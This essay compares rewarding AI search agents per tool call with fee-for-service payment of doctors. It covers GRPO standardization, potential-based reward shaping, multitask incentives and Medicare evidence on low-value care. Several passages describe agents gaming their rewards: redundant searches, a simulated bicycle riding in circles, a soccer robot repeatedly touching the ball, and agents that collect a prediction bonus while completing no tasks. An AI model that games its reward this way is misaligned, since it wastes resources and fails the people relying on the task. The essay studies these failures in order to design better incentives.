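# Rewarding AI agents for actions rather than outcomes, and the unnecessary steps that follow

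## What is the difference between rewarding an action and rewarding an outcome?

An incentive scheme can reward an action or its result. A hospital may collect a fee for each scan it performs, or a payment that depends on whether its patients recover. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by sending requests, known as tool calls, to outside programs such as a search engine or a calculator. The company training it may reward each tool call, or only a correct final answer. Rewarding each step gives the hospital or the agent a reason to take more steps than the task needs, and the extra steps use money, time or computing power and sometimes expose patients to radiation. Health economists have studied this problem in clinics for decades, but it is much newer in the training of language-model agents.

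Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, provides a clinical example. Doctors and other providers "self-refer" when they send patients to a scanner in which they have a financial interest. GAO's *Medicare* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines spending for the US Congress, followed providers who began to self-refer in 2009 by buying or leasing a machine or joining a practice that already self-referred. Their referrals for MRI and CT scans rose by about 67% on average between 2008 and 2010. For MRI alone, the average rose from 25.1 referrals to 42.0. The MRI average fell over the same period among providers whose financial position had not changed, so a general increase in scanning cannot explain the rise. GAO estimated that there were 400,000 excess referrals in 2010, which cost Medicare about $109 million. It did not establish how many of those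 scans were unnecessary, and wrote only that the extra referrals posed unacceptable risks "to the extent" that they were.

The same incentive appears in the training of search agents. In *LexiHorizon*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a language model to answer hard questions by searching the live web. A sensible query can miss the evidence because of a variant name or an unlucky choice of keywords, so they gave the agent a bonus for tool calls to encourage it to keep trying. Leaving aside penalties and a ceiling on the total, a fully correct answer receives a reward of 0.9, and each of the first 30 tool calls adds 0.0045. A wrong answer gets no bonus, because Nong and colleagues expected an unconditional bonus to encourage redundant searching. A clinic, by contrast, usually collects its scan fee whatever the scan shows.

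### Per-action, outcome and process rewards

A per-action reward is credit for performing a step, regardless of what the step contributes to the result. The first training stage of *R1-Searcher* (2025) is a nearly pure example, because the model earns credit for invoking a retrieval system and formatting its output properly, but none for answering correctly. The second stage replaces the retrieval credit with a reward for the answer.

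Other designs mix the two kinds of credit. *SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores the answer and adds a single bonus of 0.1 if the agent searched at all and got the answer at least partly right. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists a method called ReZero, in which the first retry of a search earns 1, the second γ, the third γ², and so on, so each retry earns less than the one before if γ is below 1. The reward for an extra step varies a good deal across these schemes. Under the LexiHorizon bonus, the tenth call adds as much reward as the first. In SIGHT, the 0.1 bonus stays the same however many searches follow the first, but a further search can still earn credit by improving the answer or by finding evidence that contains the correct one, which has a separate reward of 0.2.

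An outcome reward depends only on the final result. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, describes it as a sparse but unambiguous signal. The agent gets one score at the end and no indication of which steps earned it. Birch (2015), in *Paying for prevention in clinical practice*, gives a medical example, the physician to the royal court of Siam, who around 1900 received a fixed fee for every day the royal family was well. Birch doubts that a whole profession could work on those terms. Health depends on much besides medical care, so a doctor's own contribution is hard to measure, and doctors paid for results would have good reason to seek out the patients most likely to benefit.

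A process reward is a score for an intermediate step, usually for its correctness or usefulness. People sometimes confuse it with a per-action reward, which also attaches to steps but requires only counting them, not judging them. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, a second model judges each reasoning step by estimating the probability that the work so far will lead to a correct final answer. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a paper on data-analysis agents, names the sum and the mean as the typical ways to combine step scores into a reward for the whole attempt. The choice matters because, if every score is positive, the sum grows with each added step, which makes the process reward more like a per-action reward.

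### How rewards change an agent

Reinforcement learning is the procedure that turns rewards into behavior. The agent has a policy, a learned rule for choosing what to do next, which gives every possible action a probability. During training the policy attempts the same question several times, and each complete attempt, from prompt to final answer, is a rollout. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, sampled five rollouts per question when they trained an agent to use chemistry software. A program scores each rollout and compares it with the others in its group:

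advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The training step then makes choices more probable if they come from rollouts with a positive advantage, and less probable if the advantage is negative. Suppose three of five rollouts reach the right answer and receive a reward of 1, while the other two fail and receive 0. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each success has an advantage of +0.82 and each failure −1.22. In this basic form, every choice in a rollout gets the same advantage, so an unnecessary search in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the search that found the answer. If the developer also rewards searching, rollouts with many searches gain a higher advantage within their group, and the policy gradually shifts toward them.

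### Four ways to pay a clinician

Payment methods in medicine differ in what triggers payment, and therefore in who bears the cost when a clinician does one more thing.

| Method | What triggers a payment | Who bears the cost of an extra service |
|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | Each visit, test or procedure | The payer (an insurer, the state or the patient) |
| Salary | A period of time worked | The employer |
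| Capitation | Each enrolled patient, per period | The provider |
| Bundled payment | Each episode of care, such as a hip replacement and its recovery | The provider, within the episode |

Suppose a test costs a clinic $60 to perform and carries a fee of $100. Under fee-for-service, each extra test leaves the clinic $40 better off and the payer covers the bill, so the payer bears the financial risk of high volume (Rudmik, Wranik and Rudisill-Michaelsen, 2014, *Physician payment methods*). Under capitation, the same test leaves the clinic $60 worse off, because the provider keeps whatever it saves below a fixed sum and loses whatever it spends above it (*Contract Design*). A bundled payment works the same way within an episode of care, but a new episode brings a new payment, and *Using decision trees to determine participation in bundled payments in sepsis cases* describes it as a hybrid between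 capitation and fee-for-service. A doctor on a flat salary neither gains nor loses from the test, and the employer absorbs the $60.

Birch points out that any income is possible under any method of payment, and that the method determines only what the provider must do to earn it. A higher fee may not lead to more services. In Birch's example, a provider who performs 200 services at $50 earns $10,000. If the fee rises to $60, the same provider can cut back to 180 services and earn $10,800. *Outsourced eye care in the Finnish capital region* warns that fee-for-service can lead to undertreatment as well as overuse, since the provider decides what a paid visit includes.

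Real contracts blend these methods, and a hospital can be paid in one way and pay its doctors in another. *Physician Compensation Arrangements and Financial Performance Incentives in US Health Systems* (Reid, Tom and colleagues, 2022) studied 31 physician organizations in 22 health systems. Volume of work affected primary care doctors' pay in 83.9% of the organizations and specialists' pay in 93.3%. Where it did, it accounted for roughly 70% of pay on average. A doctor on a hospital's payroll may therefore face much the same incentive as one who bills for each procedure, even if the insurer now pays the hospital in some other way.

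### When a step is unnecessary

Doing more can be appropriate. Rudmik and colleagues call additional care "productivity" when it is appropriate and "supplier-induced demand" when it is not, and they concede that the two are hard to tell apart. Distinguishing them requires a definition of waste that does not simply count steps.

A step is unnecessary if it does not raise the chance of a good outcome enough to justify the time and resources it takes. The step's marginal contribution is the chance of success with it minus the chance without it, judged by what was known when the decision was made. A scan that comes back clear may therefore have been well worth ordering.

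In an invented example, an agent has to answer a factual question and may search up to four times. A correct answer is worth 1, and each search subtracts 0.05 for computing and delay.

| Searches | Chance of a correct answer | Gain from the last search | Success minus cost | Success plus 0.10 per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | **0.80** | 1.10 |
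| 3 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.72 | **1.32** |

Two searches are best if we subtract 0.05 for each search. The third raises success by only 0.02, so it is unnecessary in the sense above, though it would be worth making if the deduction were 0.01. The fourth doesn't raise success, so it is unnecessary however small the deduction. Trained agents do make searches like the fourth. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a model that issued many nearly identical queries while its accuracy stayed the same.

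Judging one search at a time works here because each search gains less than the one before it. It can mislead when steps are useful only together, as when one search finds a person's name and the next uses it. Those two searches should be judged as a pair.

A wrong step is different from an unnecessary one. *What causes increasing and unnecessary use of radiological investigations?*, drawing on European referral guidelines, groups together several kinds of wasteful imaging, including repeated scans, scans unlikely to change the patient's treatment, and the wrong scan. The first two are unnecessary and can be fixed by doing fewer scans, but a patient who got the wrong scan may well have needed a different one. Wrong steps can also do harm. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that are led by a misguided query to irrelevant text, invent connections there and never recover. In the example, this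 would be a search that lowered the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.70, which would be bad even if the search used no resources.

A high cost alone does not make a step unnecessary either. If the first search cost 0.20 instead of 0.05, the agent should still make it, because success minus cost would rise from 0.50 to 0.60.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) defines necessity more strictly. It counts a tool call as necessary if a competent model could not answer the question correctly without the tool. That rule is easier to apply because it requires only a yes or no, while the marginal definition requires probabilities that nobody observes directly. But it fits the example badly. The agent is right half the time without searching, so a strict reader might reject the first search, even though it is worth six times its cost. A lenient reader who accepts that the question calls for searching has no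 obvious reason to reject the fourth search. The paper's judge, itself a language model, receives the question, the type of tool and the text of the request, but not the results of earlier calls, which are what make a further search redundant.

Now suppose the developer rewards the agent with 0.10 for each search as well as 1 for a correct answer, and leaves the cost of searching out of the reward. As the last column of the table shows, the reward rises with every search, even the fourth, which adds 0.10 without improving the chance of success. Four searches earn the highest reward only because the example stops there. With the chance of success still at 0.92, a fifth search would bring the reward to 1.42 and a sixth to 1.52. Measured by correct answers minus the cost of searching, an agent that searches four times is worth 0.72, less than the 0.75 of an agent that searches once and answers.

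## Why does a reward for each action produce more actions than the task needs?

In the invented example, each extra search added 0.10 to the agent's reward and never lowered its chance of success, so another search always increased its expected reward. The case of a doctor who profits from every test is slightly different, because further tests eventually begin to harm the patient. The size of the profit and the weight the doctor gives to the patient's welfare determine how far past that point the doctor goes.

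### Where a clinician stops

Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, modeled a doctor who decides how many services, q, a patient receives during a hospital stay. The patient's benefit in dollars, B(q), rises to a peak and then falls, because a longer stay uses up the patient's time and risks infection and other harm from treatment. The patient has full insurance and accepts whatever the doctor prescribes. The doctor cares about both the patient's benefit and the hospital's profit, and a is the weight the doctor gives a dollar of benefit relative to a dollar of profit, so the two count equally when a = 1. Ellis and McGuire thought that a most likely lies between 0 and 1, because hospitals have bargaining power over doctors and patients do little shopping around.

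Now suppose each service brings in m dollars more than it costs. The doctor maximizes

mq + aB(q)

and so adds services as long as m + aB′(q) is positive, where B′(q) is the benefit of one more service. The stopping point is

B′(q) = −m/a

If m is positive, the right-hand side is negative, so the doctor continues past the peak of B(q) and the last services leave the patient worse off. Ellis and McGuire discuss this case only in words, because their formal treatment of the older payment system assumes that hospitals exactly recover their costs. The equation still follows from their condition for the doctor's best choice. The profit in their model belongs to the hospital, but the algebra is the same for a doctor who owns the practice and keeps the margin.

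The earlier test costs $60 and carries a fee of $100, so m = 40. We assume that the benefit of one more service is 200 − 20q dollars. The table compares the fee with two other ways of paying.

| Payment | Margin m | Weight a | Services | Benefit to patient | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of $100 per service | $40 | 0.5 | 14 | $840 | $0 |
| Fee of $100 per service | $40 | 1 | 12 | $960 | $240 |
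| Exact cost of each service | $0 | any above 0 | 10 | $1,000 | $400 |
| Fixed sum per stay | −$60 | 1 | 7 | $910 | **$490** |
| Fixed sum per stay | −$60 | 0.5 | 4 | $640 | $400 |

Seven services are best. The next three help the patient, but by less than they cost, and a doctor has no reason to withhold them when an insurer reimburses the cost. Every service after the tenth harms the patient. Under the fee, even a doctor who values the patient's benefit as highly as profit gives 12 services. A doctor who values it half as highly as profit gives 14, at which point the care as a whole is worth no more than it costs. If the doctor gives the patient's benefit no weight (a = 0), the model sets no limit on the number of services.

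With a fixed payment, the hospital loses $60 on each service, and a doctor with a = 0.5 stops too early. Ellis and McGuire therefore proposed paying a smaller fixed sum and reimbursing part of the cost, and showed that the best fraction to reimburse is 1 − a. In the example, reimbursing half of the cost brings that doctor back to seven services. Some payment per service can thus be useful when the doctor gives the patient too little weight.

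They also noticed that when reimbursement more than covers costs, hospitals have a reason to compete for doctors who believe in extensive treatment, so the volume of care can rise even if no individual doctor changes how they practice.

The stopping rule also applies to a search agent. With the earlier bonus of 0.10 per search, another search raises the expected reward unless it lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

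### Supplier-induced demand

Patients can decline a test, so a doctor who wants to perform more tests may have to persuade them. Pauly (1980), in *Physician Information and the Consumer's Demand for Care*, considered what would happen if patients believed everything their doctors told them. Only the doctors' scruples would then keep demand below the level that maximizes their income.

Economists call this use of a doctor's influence supplier-induced demand, or physician-induced demand, though not all of them define it the same way. McGuire (2000), in *Physician agency*, distinguishes three ways in which a doctor can affect the quantity of care. The doctor can set the quantity directly, since patients cannot resell a medical service to one another. The doctor can also raise or lower the quality of a visit, which changes how many visits patients want. Or the doctor can use superior knowledge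 to change what patients want, and McGuire reserves the term for this last method. Rudmik and colleagues apply it to any inappropriate volume of care. Talking a reluctant patient into a scan that the patient needs is therefore induced demand under McGuire's definition but not under theirs.

Persuading patients to have more care takes doctors time and may trouble their consciences. In the models that *Physician-Induced Demand* reviews, doctors keep persuading until the burden of doing a little more would outweigh the gain. The amount of care should therefore depend on fees, doctors' incomes and patients' knowledge.

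The idea has long been controversial. The Incidental Economist's *Physician behavior and demand inducement* suggests that this is partly because it conflicts with the usual assumption that supply and demand are independent. It is also hard to test. *The Relative Importance of Physician-induced Demand in the Demand for Medical Care* (1983) examines the hypothesis that having more doctors leads to more treatment and higher prices because doctors try to maintain their incomes. But more treatment could also mean that patients had previously gone without it. *Physician agency and patient survival* makes the same point about changes in doctors' pay. Its example is a Medicare fee change that led to more chemotherapy and longer survival for lung cancer patients. An increase in services after a payment change is therefore weak evidence of waste unless we also know what happened to the patients.

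During training, the program that computes an agent's reward adds the bonus for every call that meets the stated conditions, so the agent does not have to persuade anyone. This is much as in the Ellis-McGuire model, where the insured patient accepts every service.

### Effort moves toward the measured task

The models so far explain why an agent takes a rewarded step too often. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained what happens to the work that earns no reward. They began with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of whatever the tests covered. Holmström and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing test answers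 to students to improve her own performance rating.

In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose the worker does some of each task, and leave aside the risk that comes from noisy measurement. The best reward for a unit of measured work is then

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much a unit of measured work raises the worker's cost of doing another unit of unmeasured work, and C₂₂ is how much a unit of unmeasured work raises that same cost. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that each unit of measured work displaces. If a unit of measured work is worth $10 and displaces half a unit of unmeasured work worth $12 a unit, the best reward is $4. If the unmeasured work is worth $30 a unit,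 the best reward is −$5, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is valuable. If the tasks make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should exceed $10.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. The contractor can shift effort freely between the two, so any bonus for speed draws all the effort into speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum, even if the contractor does not mind financial risk. This result assumes that people do a certain amount of work without any incentive, since otherwise a contractor on a fixed sum would do nothing.

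For a search agent, the measured task is making calls. Choosing a good query, reading the results and recognizing when the evidence is sufficient are much harder to count. When the agent has a limited number of words or steps for each attempt, extra calls leave less room for these activities. If the agent has plenty of room for both, the multitask argument is weaker, and the main harm from the bonus is the extra calls. Evidence from medicine is mixed. Rudmik and colleagues warn that bonuses for clinical targets may reduce care in areas without a bonus, but they also cite a UK study by Doran and colleagues that found no such decline.

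Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the multitask model to AI agents. They assume that the quality of an agent's work has more aspects than its developer evaluates, and that the agent has a fixed budget of effort. They prove that if training makes the agent respond to the evaluation at all, effort moves away from the unevaluated aspects. They expect tools to worsen the problem because each tool, and each pair of tools that interact, adds something to evaluate. If every pair interacts, 10 tools have at least 55 aspects of quality and 20 tools have at least 210. A developer whose spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools will then evaluate a shrinking share of these aspects. The paper contains no experiments, and its count treats trivial and important interactions alike, so the shrinking share does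 not measure how much useful work would be lost.

### Bonuses that an agent can collect in a loop

Researchers who trained simulated vehicles and robots encountered the same incentive well before anyone trained language models to search. They often add small rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping, because an agent rewarded only at the final goal may never reach it by chance.

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point (Klassen 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Similarly, a robot soccer player given a bonus for getting the ball can "vibrate" against it, touching it again and again without ever trying to score (Parr 2024, *Shaping*).

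Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to the form of the bonus and identified a form that avoids them. The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s that the agent can be in. A state closer to the goal might have a higher potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

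F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. If γ is 1, the agent earns the increase in potential when it moves to a better state and pays the same amount back when it returns.

In Klassen's bicycle example, which has no discounting, each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every step toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1 point, and an agent that repeats this often enough collects more than the goal is worth. If the designer instead assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to positions along the route and adds the change in potential to each step's reward, a step forward still earns 2 but a step back loses 4. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, the same as with no bonus.

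The same cancellation works for a loop of any length. Along a path, the potential of each state in between is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. In a loop these are the same state, so the bonuses sum to zero. When γ is below 1, the discounted bonuses over an unlimited future add up to −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and leaves their ranking unchanged.

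A designer could put a bonus for tool calls into this form, but the agent would lose the bonus when it finished. If the potential is b times the number of calls so far, with no discounting, each call raises the potential by b and earns the agent b. The finished attempt must have one fixed potential, say zero, however many calls came before it. An agent that has made four calls therefore loses 4b when it gives its answer, whereas an ordinary per-action reward would let it keep the 4b.

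The theorem guarantees that a policy is best with the bonus exactly when it is best without it. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added bonus may make a worse policy the best one, unless the designer knows more about the task. Even so, a per-call bonus does not ruin every task. The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. Parr points out that a badly chosen potential can waste exploration and slow learning down, although the best policy remains the same. The original reward may also be faulty. If it ignores the resources a search uses, an agent can search too much with or without shaping.

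### Why a tiny bonus can dominate

Many developers train language-model agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the advantage formula from the previous section. The usual version, given in *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025), adds a small constant to the standard deviation to keep the division stable. Dividing by the standard deviation can give a very small bonus a large effect.

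Suppose four rollouts all answer correctly, after 1, 1, 2 and 4 tool calls. Each earns 1 for the answer and b for every call, so the rewards are 1 + b, 1 + b, 1 + 2b and 1 + 4b. Their mean is 1 + 2b, and the rewards differ from it by −b, −b, 0 and 2b. The standard deviation is the square root of (b² + b² + 0 + 4b²) ÷ 4, or about 1.22b. Dividing each difference by 1.22b cancels b.

| Tool calls | Reward if b = 0.1 | Reward if b = 0.001 | Advantage in both cases |
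|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.001 | −0.82 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.001 | −0.82 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.002 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.004 | 1.63 |

The small constant prevents this cancellation only when the bonus is tiny. If the constant is one millionth, the advantages don't shrink noticeably until b is also around a millionth. Some programs divide by the sample standard deviation instead, which gives advantages of −0.71, −0.71, 0 and 1.41, again regardless of the size of b.

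Without the bonus, all four rewards would equal 1 and every advantage would be zero. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) notes that such groups contribute nothing to the training update. The bonus makes the same group push the policy toward more calls at full strength.

The bonus has less effect when a group contains both correct and incorrect answers. With b = 0.01, if the rollout with four calls gets the answer wrong and receives only its bonus, its advantage is −1.73, and the three correct rollouts have advantages of 0.57, 0.57 and 0.59. The second call then raises a correct rollout's advantage by only 0.02, compared with 0.82 when all four rollouts are correct. As an agent improves at its training questions, more of its groups contain only correct answers, so the number of calls determines the direction of more of its updates.

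The LexiHorizon bonus is 0.0045 per call, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer. In a group of correct rollouts below the 30-call ceiling, this kind of standardization would give it the same effect as a bonus a hundred times larger. A single bonus for having searched, like the one in SIGHT, would cancel out if every rollout in the group searched. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with only two rollouts, standardization preserves just the sign of the difference between their rewards. A correct rollout with 30 calls would then beat a correct one with two calls by the same margin as a correct one with three calls would.

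Gwak and Ritter (2026) report the same cancellation in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, where they rewarded a model for features of its reasoning. They limited this reward adjustment to 0.05 so that it could never outweigh the difference between agreeing and disagreeing with the majority answer. But when every rollout in a group gave the same answer, the weight they had chosen for the adjustment approximately canceled out.

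The clearest experiment involved groups in which every rollout failed. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and a small bonus for correctly predicting the next observation. At each bonus weight tested (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), success fell to 1% or less, compared with 49.5% without the bonus. The agents learned to predict almost perfectly, but they used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success was 51.6%, close to the 52.6% for an agent with neither the division nor the bonus.

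Like Ng and colleagues' form, Wang's bonus rewarded changes in a score, but the score measured the agent's own predictions, and the theorem requires a potential that does not depend on the policy. The size of the collapse may be different for search agents, because Wang rewarded predictions rather than tool calls and standardized over individual steps. The cancellation applies to search agents too, because it depends only on the arithmetic.

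According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in the standardized update grows as the rewards within a group become more alike. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the main difference between three popular training methods. One of them, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. Without the division, the advantages in the example with b = 0.001 would be −0.001, −0.001, 0 and 0.002. The policy would still move toward more calls, but much more slowly.

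### How a trained agent differs from a paid clinician

A doctor's weight a comes from outside the payment scheme, from training, professional ethics and concern for the patient. McGuire's review finds empirical support for the view that doctors do not simply maximize profit. An agent may bring habits from earlier training, but during reinforcement learning the developer sets both the bonus and the reward for a good outcome. When every rollout in a group succeeds, the reward for the answer cancels out, so a is in effect zero for that group. The Ellis-McGuire model has no stopping point when a is zero.

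Doctors also have limited time, and testing one patient leaves less of it for others. A generous fee for one service may therefore partly shift which services they provide instead of increasing the total. A developer, however, can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and each copy makes as many calls as its limits permit.

A doctor's existing income can also affect how they respond to fees. In McGuire and Pauly's (1991) model, doctors maximize profit if their income doesn't affect their choices, and aim for a target income if it affects them very strongly. A doctor with a target might respond to a higher fee by doing less. McGuire's later review rejects the target-income hypothesis, but an extra dollar may still matter less to a doctor who already earns a lot. Group standardization has no similar income effect. If the four correct rollouts had made 2, 2, 4 and 8 calls instead of 1,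 1, 2 and 4, their advantages would have been the same.

Finally, doctors respond to current fees and may change their behavior when the fees change, though Ellis and McGuire expected the response to be slow at first because of established practice, patients' expectations and the threat of malpractice suits. An agent in everyday use typically receives no reward. It acts on probabilities fixed during training, and a habit can persist after the bonus that produced it is removed. In one of Wang's runs, the bonus shrank gradually to zero, but the agent had already begun to fail and did not recover during roughly 30 further updates with almost no bonus. In another run, the bonus disappeared early, before performance began to decline, and the agent finished with a success rate of 40.1%.

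An agent that has learned to search too much could keep doing so after the developer removes the bonus for each search, because a correct answer then earns the same reward after nine searches as after one. If all the rollouts in a group are correct, every advantage is zero, so that group doesn't train the agent to search less.

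## How much does paying clinicians per procedure add to low-value care?

Ellis and McGuire's model predicts that a doctor who profits from each service will provide more services, and that the last few will do the patient no good. Researchers have to test these two predictions separately, because a fee may also encourage care that patients need and were not getting. There is good evidence that doctors provide more of a service when they earn more for it, but much less that the extra services are low-value care, meaning care whose expected benefit is too small to justify its harms and costs. Low-value care is common in the fee-for-service part of Medicare, but salaried doctors provide it too, and nobody has established how much of it the fees cause. In one large recent comparison, 35% of operations were low-value under fee-for-service and 20% under salary, but measured differences between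 the two groups explain more than half of that gap.

### Finding low-value care in insurance claims

An insurance claim shows what a doctor did, when, and for which diagnosis, but usually not why. Schwartz, Landon and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Low-Value Care in Medicare*, wrote rules for finding low-value services in claims. They started from published lists of wasteful care, such as those from the American Board of Internal Medicine Foundation's Choosing Wisely campaign, and kept a service only if claims could separate likely waste from appropriate use reasonably well. They excluded scans for blood clots in the lung, for example, because a claim doesn't show how likely a clot seemed before the scan. They applied the resulting 26 measures to the 2009 claims of about 1.36 million patients aged 65 or over.

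Most measures of low-value care have a broad and a narrow version. For example, the broad measure of unneeded colorectal cancer screening covers patients over 75, and the narrow one covers only those over 85. The broad version finds more waste but also counts some reasonable tests, perhaps for a very healthy 76-year-old. The narrow version counts fewer reasonable tests but misses more waste. With the broad versions, 42% of patients received at least one low-value service in a year, and these services made up 2.7% of spending, according to Schwartz (2015), in *Measuring Health Care Quality and Value*. With the narrow versions, the figures were 25% and 0.6%.

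The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises the US Congress, has since applied an updated set of 31 measures to every fee-for-service Medicare claim from 2023 (*Ambulatory care*, 2026).

| Fee-for-service Medicare, 2023 | Broad definitions | Narrow definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Low-value services per 100 patients | 74 | 36 |
| Patients who received at least one | 37% | 23% |
| Spending | $5.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
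| Back scans for nonspecific pain, per 100 patients | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Colon cancer screening in older adults, per 100 patients | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Stress tests for stable heart disease, per 100 patients | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The low-value services that patients receive most often differ from those that cost the most in total. Under the broad definitions, PSA tests (a blood test for prostate cancer) in men over 75 occurred 11.1 times per 100 patients and cost $97 million. Stents and similar procedures for stable heart disease occurred only 0.3 times per 100 patients but cost $1.17 billion, about a fifth of the total.

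The estimate also depends on which services are counted. Kim and Fendrick (2025), in *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare*, estimated $4.4 billion a year even with strict definitions, including $0.8 billion paid by patients. They counted 47 services instead of 31 and scaled their result up to everyone in Medicare, including people in private Medicare plans.

Rules of this kind miss some low-value services and flag some appropriate ones. *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending* cites a check of similar measures against medical records, in which the median measure flagged 80% of the low-value services and correctly did not flag 88% of the others. If 20 of 100 scans were low-value, a measure with that accuracy would flag 16 of them, along with about 10 of the 80 appropriate scans. More than a third of the roughly 26 flagged scans would be mistakes.

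All of these patients were in fee-for-service Medicare, and some would have received the same services from a salaried doctor, so neither $2.0 billion nor $5.9 billion is an estimate of how much fee-for-service adds. Estimating that requires comparing doctors who are paid in different ways.

### Randomized and laboratory evidence

The most direct test in a working clinic was small. In *Physician Reimbursement by Salary or Fee-for-Service*, Hickson, Altemeier and Perrin (1987) randomly assigned pediatric residents (doctors in specialist training) to a salary or a fee for each visit. Over nine months, the residents on fees saw each patient an average of 2.70 times, 22% more than the 2.21 times for those on salary. Nearly all of the difference came from visits by healthy children, which averaged 1.42 per patient under fees and 0.99 under salary.

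Some of these extra visits exceeded the American Academy of Pediatrics' recommended schedule, so they were probably of low value. But the residents paid by fee also missed fewer of the recommended visits, and their patients made fewer emergency visits (0.12 per patient, compared with 0.22). The fees therefore led to both useful and unneeded care, which can't be told apart by counting visits alone.

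Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides in advance how much care is best for each patient. In *How payment systems affect physicians' provision behaviour*, Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011) asked medical students to choose how many services to give imaginary patients. The students gave significantly more under fee-for-service than under capitation, a fixed payment per patient. The extra services left patients who needed a lot of care better off than under capitation, but left those who needed little worse off.

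In *Custom-made health-care*, Keser, Montmarquette and colleagues (2020) tested both payment methods on the same 23 health care students in Montreal. Each student treated 36 imaginary patients and could give each patient 0 to 10 services. For each patient, the students saw a table of their own profit and the patient's benefit at every number of services. The benefit was real money, which went to a medical charity.

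For one of the illnesses, a student paid by fee-for-service made a profit of 6.5 units by providing five services and 8.3 by providing ten. Under capitation, the student received 12 units regardless of how many services they provided, so profit was highest when they provided none. On average, fee-for-service patients received more than twice as many services as capitation patients with the same illness and the same needs. The students generally provided too many services to fee-for-service patients and too few to capitation patients. About half of the students mostly pursued profit, and only one or two consistently put the patient's benefit first.

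Those results support both of the model's predictions, but they do not show how large the effect is in practice. The experimenters chose the profits, and different fees would have produced a different amount of excess care. The imaginary patients accepted everything, and the students could see exactly where further care became harmful, which real doctors rarely can. The stakes were also small, since the students earned an average of CAN$18.27 for about 75 minutes.

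It is less clear whether students are a good substitute for doctors. Reif, Hafner and Seebauer (2020), in *Physician Behavior under Prospective Payment Schemes*, ran their experiment with both groups and found that doctors behaved much like students given the same medical framing. They also cite an earlier experiment in which doctors gave patients less benefit than students did. Doctors may therefore be no more resistant to these incentives than the students were.

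### When pay or fees change

Hemenway, Killen and colleagues (1990), in *Physicians' Responses to Financial Incentives*, studied 15 doctors at Health Stop, a chain of walk-in clinics that replaced a flat hourly wage with a scheme that offered bonuses based on the revenue each doctor generated. Comparing the same months before and after the change, they found that the doctors ordered 23% more laboratory tests and 16% more X-rays per visit, and that visits per month rose by 12%. Because the study followed the same doctors, differences between doctors cannot explain the increase. But it had no comparison group, so something else that changed between the two periods could have contributed, and the counts do not show how many of the added tests helped patients.

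Clemens and Gottlieb (2014) used a stronger design in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* In 1997 Medicare redrew the areas it uses to adjust doctors' fees for local costs. This raised fees in some places relative to others for reasons that had little to do with local patients, so later differences in care are easier to attribute to the fees. On average, a 2% increase in fees led to a 3% increase in care. Elective procedures such as cataract surgery responded much more strongly than services where doctors have less discretion.

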